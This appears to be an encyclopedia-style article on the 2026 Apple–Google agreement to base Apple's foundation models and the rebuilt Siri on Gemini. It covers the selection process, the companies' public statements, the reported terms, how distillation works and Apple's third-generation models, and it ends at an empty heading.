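# The 2026 Apple–Google Gemini agreement: terms and structure

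## Why Apple needed an outside model, and how it chose Google

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a two-paragraph joint statement, which Google (2026) posted on its blog. Apple would base the next generation of its own AI models on Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, and on Google's cloud technology. It would use the new models in its products, including a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, Siri. The companies did not disclose the terms, as Bloomberg noted in *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), and have not published the contract since. The rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, reached the public on September 14, 2026, when Apple (2026) began to release iOS 27, the current version of the iPhone's operating system.

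Most of what is publicly known about how Apple chose Google comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources, and most of those reports trace back to one journalist, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. Gurman named Google as the partner more than two months before the announcement, which gives the rest of the account some credibility, but neither company has confirmed the details.

### The models, the assistant and the cloud

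Synced's *Apple Intelligence* (2024) defines a foundation model as a neural network that a developer trains on vast amounts of raw data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is typically unsupervised, so nobody labels the data by hand. A language model, for instance, learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Training produces a large set of numbers called parameters, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size.

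Adapting a base model comes after training it and costs far less. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2024 technical paper, describes adapters, small add-ons that Apple trains on top of a base model so that one model can serve many features. Apple also found that better general training of the base model improved all the features, so a weak base model would hold back every feature built on it.

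Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features built into its operating systems. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released the first features that October. They rewrite and refine text, sort and summarize notifications, make playful images and take some actions inside apps. Siri, which people speak or type requests to, has been on the iPhone since 2011. Apple presented a far more capable Siri as part of Apple Intelligence but failed to deliver it on time.

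The Apple Foundation Models (AFM) behind these features run either on the device or on servers. A small model on the device can answer quickly without the user's data having to leave it. The device's memory limits the model's size because a conventional model needs all its parameters in active memory at once, as Apple explained in June 2026 when it introduced the third generation of AFM. Harder requests go to larger models on servers running Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple designed so that no one but the user, not even Apple, can read the user's data. In 2024, Apple described two language models, one with about 3 billion parameters for the device and a larger one for the server. The third generation has five models, two for devices and three for servers, which Apple calls "custom-built in collaboration with Google."

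Gemini is the name of both a family of AI models that Google has been releasing since December 2023 and the Google chatbot that runs on them. The agreement with Apple concerns the models. Google Cloud is Google's business that rents computing to other companies, including time on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs itself. Kahn and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* that these chips may be cheaper and faster than Nvidia's for running AI models, and that they have helped Google Cloud win customers.

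### The Siri that Apple promised and postponed

At its developers' conference in June 2024, Apple showed a version of Siri that would draw on a user's personal context, respond to what was on the screen and control more functions within apps. In Apple's best-known example, the user asks, "When is Mom's flight landing?"

The question is easy for a person, and Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) explains why it is hard for an assistant. Siri already knew who "Mom" was, but at the time it was far from able to do the rest. It would have to find the flight in the user's email or text messages, recognize that the question was about a current trip rather than a past one, and look up that flight's live status. It would also have to be right every time, because someone might drive to the airport based on the answer.

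Apple had promised these features for iOS 18, the operating system it released in autumn 2024. In March 2025 an Apple spokeswoman, Jacqueline Roy, told Daring Fireball that they would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to roll them out "in the coming year." Such announcements are rare for Apple, which seldom announces a product before it is ready. Apple had advertised the features with the iPhone 16, and some buyers filed a class action lawsuit, as Kahn and Nolan recount.

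The statement to Daring Fireball did not give a reason for the delay. iClarified's *Apple in Talks to Use Google Gemini for Siri* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg, attributes it to engineering problems. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway* (2025), Apple met major obstacles, reorganized the leadership and started over with a new system.

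The evidence that Apple's own models were to blame is indirect but mostly consistent. In the technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (July 2025), Apple wrote that its device and server models matched or beat open models of comparable size. This result is respectable but limited, because an assistant that must plan several steps across a person's email, calendar and apps competes with the best models of any size.

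Outside researchers later tested the server model and reported the results in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). When they showed the model five worked examples before each question, it scored noticeably below Apple's published figures. When they gave no examples and had it reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. The model trailed Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude by more than either discrepancy, and it was even further behind the top of the May 2026 rankings on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test across many subjects. The exact gaps deserve some caution because Apple did not state how it had prompted its model in 2025, the rivals' scores also came without that information, and the rankings include models that did not exist when Apple was choosing. Still, differences in prompting are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

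The Gemini model that Apple was reportedly about to license was also eight times the size of Apple's own server model, with 1.2 trillion parameters compared with 150 billion, according to the Bloomberg reporting quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. Parameter counts are a crude guide to quality, but Apple evidently thought size mattered, because by August 2025 it had reportedly begun testing a trillion-parameter model of its own.

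None of this proves that a better model would have saved the 2024 version of Siri, because connecting an assistant safely to private data inside hundreds of apps is hard with any model. Apple's next steps are the strongest sign that it saw the model as a bottleneck.

### Anthropic, OpenAI, then Google

*Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (Bloomberg, June 30, 2025) reported that Apple had talked about Siri with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For a trial, Apple had asked each of them to prepare a version of its model that would work on Apple's own cloud servers. Much of the eventual arrangement was already present in that request, since Apple wanted a model it could run on servers it controlled, rather than just permission to send Siri's questions to another company's chatbot. SiliconANGLE's *Apple reportedly considering using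 tech from OpenAI or Anthropic* (2025), again citing Gurman, reported that Apple was leaning toward Anthropic at that stage.

Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* first reported on August 22, 2025, that Apple had recently approached Google about a custom model to serve as the foundation of the new Siri, and that Google had started training one that could run on Apple's servers. Apple was building two versions of Siri in what Gurman called a bake-off: Linwood, which ran on Apple's own models, and Glenwood, which ran on outside technology. Mike Rockwell, whom Apple had recently put in charge of the Siri overhaul, oversaw Glenwood.

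Gurman also reported that Apple's executives had long regarded Anthropic as the leading candidate, but that its financial terms led them to bring in others, including Google (quoted in Reece, 2025). Reece, a blogger, commented that this was not the time to be cheap.

In early November 2025, Gurman reported that Google had beaten Anthropic, and on November 5 Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) said that Apple and Google were finalizing an agreement after "an extensive evaluation period." Google won on price rather than model performance, according to 9to5Mac's account of the reporting. MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) summarized a January 2026 podcast interview in which Gurman said Apple had planned to rebuild Siri around Claude and, until a few months earlier, had not intended to use Google. Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with steep increases.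 Apple nevertheless kept using Claude heavily inside the company, for product development and internal tools, with custom versions running on its own servers.

This seems to conflict with the joint statement, in which Apple gives capability as its reason for choosing Google. The two accounts can both be true. Apple may have found several models good enough and chosen the cheapest, or it may have counted cost and the ability to serve a very large number of users as part of what makes a foundation "capable." But a joint announcement with a new supplier was unlikely to mention that the supplier was cheaper. Gurman's account is more informative about what decided the choice, and Apple's continued use of Claude fits it well. Gemini was not necessarily the worse model, though, and no outsider has seen the results of the bake-off.

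Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, offered Kahn and Nolan a further theory. Apple does not let partners train on its users' data, and because Google owns its cloud, it could perhaps give privacy and intellectual property guarantees that OpenAI and Anthropic could not match. No report from inside the negotiations confirms this theory.

The deal also grew beyond Siri. In August 2025 some Apple leaders had reportedly considered outside models for other Apple Intelligence features, but Apple was actively looking for a supplier only for Siri. The January 2026 agreement covers the next generation of Apple Foundation Models as a whole.

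### OpenAI's reported refusal

A few days after the announcement, the Financial Times published a different account of why OpenAI was not the partner. OpenAI declined to comment, but a person close to it told the newspaper that in autumn 2025 the company had made "a conscious decision" not to supply Apple with custom models and had chosen to concentrate on its own AI device. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* quotes the passage and notes that OpenAI may have turned down an offer, or may only have decided that it would refuse if Apple made one.

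Apple may no longer have been seriously considering OpenAI when OpenAI made its decision in the autumn. Google was already training a model for Apple in August, and by early November the reported finalists were Google and Anthropic. The source also had an obvious interest in presenting a lost contract as OpenAI's own choice.

The motive is still believable. OpenAI is developing a device with Jony Ive, formerly Apple's chief designer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in December 2025 that he saw Apple as OpenAI's main long-term rival. It would have been odd for OpenAI to assign engineers to building the model behind that rival's flagship assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that Apple was wary of OpenAI and considered Google's Pixel phones less of a threat than the device OpenAI and Ive were building.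 In either case, Apple said it would keep its existing ChatGPT integration.

### What Apple and Google already did together

Google has for years paid Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser. Most reports put the payment at around $20 billion a year, according to iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google's Brain Over OpenAI's Ambition*. Apple never built its own search engine, and Kahn and Nolan observe that this has not hurt its growth. The search deal is a precedent for relying on Google for an important technology over the long term, although in that deal Google pays Apple.

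Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the companies had also nearly agreed in 2024 to have Gemini supply Siri with general knowledge about the world, the role that ChatGPT took on, but no feature came of it. That deal would have been much smaller in scope, because Siri would have passed certain questions to an outside system while Apple's own models stayed as they were.

The least visible tie between the companies was in the training of Apple's models, the first generation of which was trained on Google's hardware. Apple's paper *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that the server model was trained from scratch on 8,192 of Google's fourth-generation TPUs, arranged as eight blocks of 1,024 chips connected by the data-center network. The main training stage used 6.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Two shorter stages followed, one with more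 mathematics and code and one with longer documents.

Apple trained the device model on 2,048 TPU v5p chips, the most advanced TPUs at the time, as NBC Chicago reported in July 2024. It started with a 6.4-billion-parameter model it had trained earlier, removed the parts that contributed least, and trained what remained partly on the predictions of a stronger "teacher" model, a technique known as distillation. For all this, Apple used AXLearn, a training framework it had designed for public clouds and released as open source in 2023.

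By 2024 Apple's engineers had already trained large models in Google's data centers and had tools that worked there. This must have made Google an easier partner to take on, though there are no reports that it influenced the choice. At that time Google supplied the machines, while Apple chose the data, designed the architecture and trained the models itself. Apple wrote in June 2026 that the third generation also went through its early training on cloud TPUs. Under the new agreement, however, Google contributes to the models as well as the chips.

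## What Apple and Google have said on the record

Apple and Google have issued only one joint statement about the agreement, a four-sentence text released on January 12, 2026. The rest of the record comes from one company or the other, mostly from executives talking to investors. They have said less than the amount of press coverage suggests, but a few of their statements are informative, and reporters have misread several of these.

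The joint statement came out in an odd way for such large companies. Jim Cramer of CNBC obtained it, and Google posted it on X and on its own news site. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google*, both postings had a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI," perhaps because someone had copied the text from an image. CNBC also quoted Apple explaining why it chose Google, with "we" in place of "Apple." Apple declined to comment to CNBC on the terms of the deal, and Google pointed to the joint statement.

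### The joint statement, clause by clause

The companies wrote that they "have entered into a multi-year collaboration." They therefore had an agreement by January 12, whereas Bloomberg had described them in November as still finalizing one. "Multi-year" could mean two years or ten, and the companies gave no starting date. The term could have begun before the announcement, since Google had reportedly been training a model for Apple since August 2025. "Collaboration" could cover a license to use Gemini, a purchase of computing time, joint engineering or all of these, and Apple's rights would differ in each case.

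The statement mentions only one generation of models from this collaboration, "the next generation of Apple Foundation Models." This was the third generation, which Apple announced in June 2026. Apple has released new models about once a year, so a multi-year agreement probably covers later generations too. However, the statement does not commit Apple to building a fourth generation on Gemini or Google to supplying one.

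In January, the companies said Apple's new models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology," but they did not specify what "based on" meant. It could mean that Apple would run a lightly adjusted Gemini model under its own name, train a Gemini model's parameters further, or design its own model and train it by distillation from Gemini. The difference affects how much Apple would still have if the partnership ended. Apple gave part of the answer in its technical papers in June.

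The phrase "cloud technology" is nearly as open to interpretation. Google could be renting Apple the chips used to train the models, running the finished models in its own data centers to answer users' requests, or both. The sentence literally describes what the models are based on, which fits training better than answering requests, but it does not exclude either.

The next sentence begins "These models will help power future Apple Intelligence features," where "these models" means Apple's. By the companies' own account, then, Siri runs on Apple Foundation Models, which are based on Gemini. Headlines that say Gemini powers Siri leave out Apple's models, though how much that matters depends on how far they differ from Google's. The word "help" allows for other components, including the ChatGPT integration that Apple said it would keep. The sentence covers only "future" features, so Apple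 did not commit to moving existing ones onto the new models.

That sentence also contains the statement's only deadline, for a more personalized Siri "coming this year." Apple met that deadline in September with iOS 27. This commitment may have mattered most to Apple's customers after the missed promise of 2024.

The next clause gives only Apple's judgment. After "careful evaluation," Apple determined that Google's AI technology was "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models." This is a customer's opinion and creates no obligation for either side. Apple was judging suitability for its own models and did not call Gemini the best AI in general. Daring Fireball found the repetition of "foundation" revealing, joking that a foundation should not need a foundation, so Apple's models must not really have had one, but Apple had already trained two generations of base models itself.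 The statement is still damaging to Apple, which had been comparing outside models with its own and publicly concluded that Google's technology was the better base.

The important part for users is the last sentence, in which Google and Apple promised that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute." PCC is the name of a system with its own software and security rules, and the companies did not say whose buildings would house the servers. In January 2026 it was natural to read the sentence as a promise that requests would stay on Apple's own machines, and CNBC paraphrased it that way, as "the company's private cloud compute." Apple later extended PCC into Google's data centers. This did not contradict the statement, because the word "continue" did not rule out changes to the servers.

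*After Gemini-Siri Deal*, from the German technology site heise, also notes that this sentence does not mention Siri separately. The promise still seems to cover Siri, because two sentences earlier the companies listed the new Siri among the Apple Intelligence features. The closing words about "Apple's industry-leading privacy standards" are weaker, because Apple writes those standards and can revise them. The companies also did not say whether Google would ever receive users' data or could train on it, leaving readers to infer the answer from the design of PCC.

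### What Tim Cook added, and what he refused to say

Apple's executives took questions about the deal on January 29, when the company reported its results for the last quarter of 2025. Snell (2026) transcribed the whole call in *This is Tim*. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spent two sentences of his prepared remarks on the agreement. He said Apple was "collaborating with Google to develop the next generation of Apple Foundation Models," and that this would help power future features, including the new Siri.

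Cook's description was a little more favorable to Apple than the joint statement Apple had agreed to two weeks earlier. He replaced "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" with "collaborating with Google to develop," leaving out both Gemini and the cloud. Someone who heard only Cook might have pictured engineers from both companies working together on an Apple product. That isn't false, but the joint statement was blunter about Apple's use of Google's technology.

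The analyst Ben Reitzes then asked how Apple chose Google and whether it might share in the revenue, as it does with Google search. Cook repeated the "most capable foundation" line and said that Apple would continue to run on the device and in PCC. He said of the arrangement, "we're not releasing the details of that."

Cook declined to discuss the arrangement as a whole, so his refusal does not rule out revenue sharing. He would presumably have given the same answer whether Apple paid a flat fee, paid by usage or received a share of revenue. Reporters have had to rely on unnamed sources for the financial terms.

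Another analyst, Samik Chatterjee of JP Morgan, asked about Apple's spending and whether working with Google would change its near-term plans for PCC. Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, also declined to give details of the arrangement. He said Apple uses a "hybrid" model for data centers, combining its own capacity with that of other companies, and had built out its PCC environment the year before. Renting capacity from a company such as Google would therefore not have been new for Apple. A later questioner asked whether Apple had reserved enough capacity in case Siri proved popular. Cook said demand was hard to estimate and that Apple either had the capacity or was putting it in, but he did not say whose data centers it was in.

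Cook gave his most useful answer to Krish Sankar of TD Cowen, who asked how Apple's models would relate to those of outside companies. Cook described the technology behind the personalized Siri as a collaboration with Google and added that Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff." This is the closest statement on the record to one about exclusivity. If Apple is free to develop models without Google, the contract does not tie it to Gemini for everything. But "some of our own stuff" was unscripted, and it could mean a rival to Gemini or just the small models behind photo editing. His answer also leaves open whether Apple may buy a similar model from another supplier.

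Fortune (2026) dismissed Apple's replies on AI as "canned nonanswers." That is a fair description of what Apple said about the money, but it gives too little credit to Cook's answer to Sankar, which went beyond the joint statement.

### "Preferred cloud provider"

Google commented on the agreement six days later, during Alphabet's February 4 earnings call. Near the end of his remarks on Google Cloud, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said he was pleased that Google was working with Apple "as their preferred Cloud provider and to develop" Apple's next models based on Gemini. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, repeated the wording almost exactly a few minutes later. Both statements are in Alphabet's official transcript, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026).

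Neither man explained the new phrase, though a question from Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo gave them a chance to. Gawrelski first asked how Google would make money from AI search, then how it aligned its interests with a partner like Apple now that the relationship went beyond sharing search revenue. Schindler talked about search and advertising at some length but did not address the question about Apple.

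"Preferred" is weaker than "exclusive." It implies that Apple uses or could use other providers, and that Google comes first among them. In business the label sometimes comes with a spending commitment, a discount or the right to make the first offer, and sometimes with nothing enforceable. Apple and Google have not said which applies here. The phrase comes only from Google. It is not in the joint statement, and Cook did not use it in January. Google had good reason to describe its role as grandly as the facts allowed, because Apple's name helps Google Cloud sell computing to other large companies.

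It is harder to tell what Google is preferred for. Pichai and Schindler both said "and to develop," which, read literally, gives Google two roles. It would be Apple's preferred cloud provider, perhaps for all kinds of computing, and would also help develop the models. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, used the same phrase in April without the "and." Hall (2026), in *Google teases Gemini-powered Siri upgrade during Cloud Next keynote*, quotes him as saying that Google was helping with Apple's new models "as their preferred cloud provider to develop" them. That wording gives Google only one role, which is limited to building the models.

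A single conjunction is weak evidence, and executives' scripts do get trimmed. Two people used the longer version in front of investors, so it was probably not a slip. Still, Kurian's narrower version fits the rest of the record better. The joint statement mentions "cloud technology" only as something Apple's models are based on, and Alphabet's later remarks about Apple, in October, also concerned training models. Apple has said nothing about moving its other computing to Google, and Parekh's description of a mix of its own and outside capacity does not suggest such a move. The safest reading is that Google is Apple's first choice of cloud for developing Apple Foundation Models. A broader reading would need a statement from Apple, or a clearer one from Google.

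heise reported that Pichai's phrase had unsettled iPhone users, who wondered what it meant for their data. The phrase cannot settle that question. Apple has long relied on Google as a cloud provider for hosting data from iCloud, its online storage service, so Google was storing material for Apple's customers well before this agreement. Whether a cloud company can read what it stores or processes depends on the encryption and on who holds the keys, and a commercial label like "preferred" tells users nothing about either.

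### Kurian's keynote and a false first

Kurian spoke in Las Vegas on April 22, 2026, at Google Cloud Next, the company's annual conference for business customers. He called the deal a "monumental partnership with one of the world's most iconic brands" and said the models would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalized Siri "coming later this year."

Several outlets treated Kurian's keynote remark as the moment the deal became official. devtake's *Google's Cloud chief just confirmed the deal* (2026) described it as the first on-record confirmation from either company. Two days after the keynote, eWeek's *Google Cloud CEO Reveals Gemini-Backed Siri Overhaul Is Coming This Year* (2026) said Kurian had confirmed what Apple fans had been "whispering about for months." In May, *Google Gemini to run AI services for all the phones* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk,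 which has Google Cloud as a client, still presented the keynote as the source of the news and added that it had not come from Apple and that there had been no press release.

All of this is wrong. Apple and Google had confirmed the deal on January 12 in a joint statement on Google's site, and Cook and Pichai had each discussed it with investors since then. Kurian himself introduced the subject with the words "Earlier this year, we announced." Hall gave the correct date on the day of the keynote.

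Both Apple and Google have confirmed the agreement and its general purpose. Apple's name is on the joint statement, and its chief executive told investors on a public call that the new Siri would come out of a collaboration with Google. The mistaken claim that Kurian broke the news therefore misleads readers about Apple's role, as well as getting the order of events wrong, because it suggests that only Google has vouched for the agreement. The label "preferred cloud provider" does come from Google alone.

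Press reports also changed other details of what Kurian said. RedMonk quoted him as saying that the models "will now power" Apple's features, omitting the "help" in Hall's version, "will help power." heise's *Google Cloud* (2026), translated from German, says that Google Cloud will "operate" the new Siri, but Kurian said only that Google was helping to develop models that would help power Siri, which a company can do without running the assistant. heise also presented his "later this year" as a first hint about timing, but Apple and Google had already said in their joint statement that the new Siri was coming in 2026, so Kurian added only the word "later."

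Google does not seem to have regarded his remarks as news either. Google Cloud's official written recap of the day (2026) covers seven groups of products and mentions the snowboarder Shaun White, who appeared on stage, but it does not mention Apple.

### The rest of 2026

Alphabet held its next earnings call on April 29, a week after the conference. In the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai talked about Cloud Next and named several customers for Google's chips, including Thinking Machines Lab and Boston Dynamics, but neither he nor Schindler mentioned Apple in their prepared remarks.

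Alphabet said on that call that Google Cloud's backlog, the business that customers have signed up for but Google has not yet delivered, nearly doubled in three months, from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $462 billion at the end of March. The Apple agreement became public during those months, but Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, did not single out Apple when she explained the increase. She attributed it to demand from businesses for AI services and to the inclusion of TPU hardware sales. At the price the press has reported, about $1 billion a year, Apple's contract would be too small to notice in a rise of $222 billion.

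On October 28, Alphabet announced that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $30.71 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The most informative later remark came on the call about those results, when the company said that Apple was scaling up the pre-training of foundation models, the long first stage of training on raw data, on Google's latest generation of TPUs, according to the summary in AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*.

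According to this remark, Apple was still expanding its training work on Google's chips more than a month after iOS 27 came out, which suggests that the collaboration did not end when the promised Siri shipped. Google also describes Apple as the company doing this pre-training, so Apple is evidently doing more than putting its name on finished Gemini models.

It is less clear what the models in training are for. They could be a fourth generation that again relies on Gemini, or part of the "own stuff" that Cook mentioned in January. In the second case, Apple would be using Google's chips to reduce its need for Google's models. That would fit Pichai's statement on the same call that Google wants to offer its cloud and TPU systems broadly, even to companies that compete with Alphabet elsewhere. Google has also begun to supply TPUs for customers' own data centers, so "on Google's TPUs" does not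 necessarily mean "in Google's cloud," although Apple rented the TPUs it trained on before.

The contract is unlikely to appear in a securities filing. US rules generally require a company to file a contract only when it is material and falls outside the ordinary course of business. A payment of around $1 billion a year would be minor for either company. In the last quarter of 2025, Apple's revenue was $143.8 billion and Alphabet's was $113.8 billion. Both could reasonably treat the agreement as ordinary business.

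Press reports supply some details the companies have withheld, including the price. In April, heise reported that Apple did not plan to advertise the Gemini connection. Apple has still credited Google by name, first in January and again in June, when it described its new server and device models as built in collaboration with Google. Crediting a supplier in a technical paper is different from putting its brand on the iPhone, and neither company has said whether the contract has a rule about such branding.

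The table gives the status of each main term. "Stated" means at least one of the companies has said it publicly, and "reported" means it comes from the press.

| Term | What is public | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Multi-year," with no number of years | Stated in part |
| Price | About $1 billion a year, paid by Apple | Reported |
| Exclusivity | Google is "preferred"; Apple continues "some of our own stuff" | Stated in part |
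| Branding | Apple does not plan to advertise Gemini | Reported |
| Data | Apple Intelligence runs on Apple devices and PCC, under Apple's privacy standards | Stated, without the contract's own rules |
| Exit | No terms for ending the agreement | Undisclosed |

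## What Apple receives: Gemini technology and models of its own

In January 2026, Apple and Google wrote that Apple's new models would be "based on" Gemini. Two sets of evidence help explain what they meant. Between November 2025 and March 2026, journalists citing unnamed sources reported that Apple would get a very large custom Gemini model and wide freedom to alter it. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced five models under its own name and described how it had trained them. The two accounts are hard to match up, partly because Apple's written description does not include the word "Gemini".

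### The custom Gemini model and Apple's freedom to change it

The figure of 1.2 trillion parameters comes from Mark Gurman's reporting for Bloomberg in November 2025, and neither company has confirmed it. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on Bloomberg's reports, gives Apple's internal name for the model as Apple Foundation Models Version 10. If that is right, Apple was planning to put its own label on a model Google had built, so the name "Apple Foundation Model" does not by itself show who made a model.

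A model of that size cannot run on a phone. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so 1.2 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes. Even at two bits each, they would take up 300 gigabytes. The model could answer requests from a data center, but Apple also needed small models for the device. What Apple is allowed to do with Gemini therefore matters at least as much as the size of the original model.

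Most of the reporting on that question comes from The Information, a subscription news site. Its first report appeared right after the announcement, and 9to5Mac's *Apple to fine-tune Gemini independently, no Google branding on Siri, more* (2026) quoted the main passages on January 13. According to a person involved in the project, Apple could ask Google to change aspects of how Gemini works and could otherwise fine-tune the model on its own. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples so that it answers the way the developer prefers.

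The same person said that answers in the current prototype carried no Google or Gemini branding. Apple could still have changed this, and it does not show that the contract gives Apple a right to omit Google's name. The description matches Gurman's prediction from late 2025 that users would see an Apple interface without a flood of Google services. Gurman also expected that neither company would ever discuss the partnership publicly, which proved wrong by January.

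According to the January report, the new Siri would answer factual questions directly where the old one listed links, and it would respond at more length to users who said they felt lonely. 9to5Mac considered the second goal risky, given the documented cases of vulnerable people harming themselves after talking to chatbots. If a user asked Siri to text their mother but had not saved her under that name, Siri could search the user's messages to work out which contact she was. Technology on the device would still handle simple commands such as setting a timer. The source expected some of the features in the spring, but the rebuilt Siri did not reach the public until September, so either the source was mistaken or Apple fell behind schedule again.

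The Information's second report, by Jessica Lessin, Amir Efrati and Erin Woo, came out on March 25. Citing one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, it said Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in Apple's own data center facilities. Apple could use that access to produce smaller models, some for specific tasks and some compact enough to run on its devices.

Several outlets repeated this within a day or so, including MacTech in *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) and MacRumors in *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026). Gruber (2026) quoted it on his site, Daring Fireball. None of them had their own source, so the claim of complete access rests on one unnamed person.

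The data centers in the original sentence are Apple's, although a reader could take "its own data centers" in MacRumors' summary to mean Google's. The location matters because a customer who sends questions to a model in Google's data centers sees only what Google chooses to return. If Apple has the model on its own machines, it can also read the model's probabilities for each word and its internal calculations, both of which are useful for making a smaller copy.

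### How distillation works

The method The Information described for making the smaller models is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program then picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and, to keep the sums short, only three continuations are possible. The teacher gives Monday 0.7, Tuesday 0.2 and Friday 0.1. The student, which has had less training, gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A standard measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens w:

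D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w) / q(w)]

With the numbers above:

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. During training, the developer averages the divergence over a very large number of positions in the text and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the average. Developers often add a second term to the loss so that the student also learns from ordinary text.

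That version requires the teacher's probabilities. A developer who has only the teacher's text must use a cruder method, which treats each word the teacher outputs as the only right answer. If the teacher outputs "Monday," the student trains on that word with a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. This method discards the probabilities of 0.2 for Tuesday and 0.1 for Friday, including the information that Tuesday was a reasonable guess.

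Training on the teacher's probabilities and training on its text differ in the size and direction of each correction. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each token. When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, the correction raises Monday's score in proportion to 0.2 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.1 each, which are exactly the gaps between the two models' probabilities. When it trains on the written word "Monday," the correction is too large, raising Monday's score in proportion to 0.5 and lowering Tuesday's and Friday's in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. One time in five, the teacher writes "Tuesday," and the correction lowers Monday's score in proportion to 0.5 when it should raise it. If the teacher chooses its words at random according to its probabilities, these corrections average out to the same 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, but they vary so much that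 the student needs many more examples.

Text also has advantages, since it needs no special access and can include the teacher's reasoning. According to MacRumors' summary of the March report, Apple can have Gemini perform a series of tasks and write out its reasoning, then train a smaller model on both the answers and the reasoning. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* comments that Apple is paying for what some Chinese AI companies are allegedly doing in secret. On that view, much of what Apple bought is permission to train its own models on Gemini's output.

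According to The Information, as quoted by MacTech, a student model with full access to Gemini can also learn to imitate the internal computations behind its answers, which can work better than imitating the answers alone. Text alone is not enough for this, because the developer adds a term to the training loss that pulls some of the student's intermediate values toward the teacher's. Apple has not said whether it used this method.

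### The five models Apple announced

Apple has published the sizes of the two device models in the third generation but not of the three server models.

| Model | Runs on | Parameters | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Devices | 3 billion | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Siri's new voices, dictation |
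| AFM 3 Cloud | PCC, on Apple's chips | Not published | General server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | PCC, on Apple's chips | Not published | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | PCC, on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Not published | Complex reasoning, tasks that require using tools |

AFM 3 Core succeeds the 3-billion-parameter model that Apple has put on its devices since 2024. It is a dense model, meaning it uses all of its parameters for every token. AFM 3 Cloud improves on Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts, a server design Apple introduced in 2025. Apple says its changes made training more stable and made the model better at recalling and reasoning over material in a long request. ADM 3 Cloud creates and edits pictures, and Apple adds specialized adapters to it for particular tools, such as Spatial Reframing in the Photos app.

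Core Advanced, the most unusual of the five, has 20 billion parameters, which would not normally fit in a phone's active memory. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few at a time. In the standard design, the choice of experts changes from token to token, so all of them have to stay in active memory. Apple instead keeps the full model in flash memory, where a phone stores photos and apps. Flash is too slow to swap experts for every token, so a small dense part of the model processes the prompt first and selects a set of experts. The device loads those and combines them with others that always stay active, and the model changes its selection only occasionally as it generates the answer. The method builds on Instruction-Following Pruning, a technique from Apple's researchers.

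Outside measurements suggest that the design works as Apple describes. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, monitored Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip, using the system's own tools and opening no model files. The experts were stored in a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about two bits per parameter, and the model chose new ones about every 32 tokens. Shortly after a long request, Core Advanced and its accompanying safety models held 2.0 gibibytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. On the same 20 math problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open alternative but scored lowest of the four models tested. The low score was to be expected, since Apple's developer guide lists basic math, code and logical reasoning among the tasks to avoid giving the device model.

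The architectures that Apple explains in any detail are based on its own ideas, from either its 2025 models or its published research. The largest gap in Apple's account is Cloud Pro, for which it describes only the uses and the hardware.

### How Apple trained them

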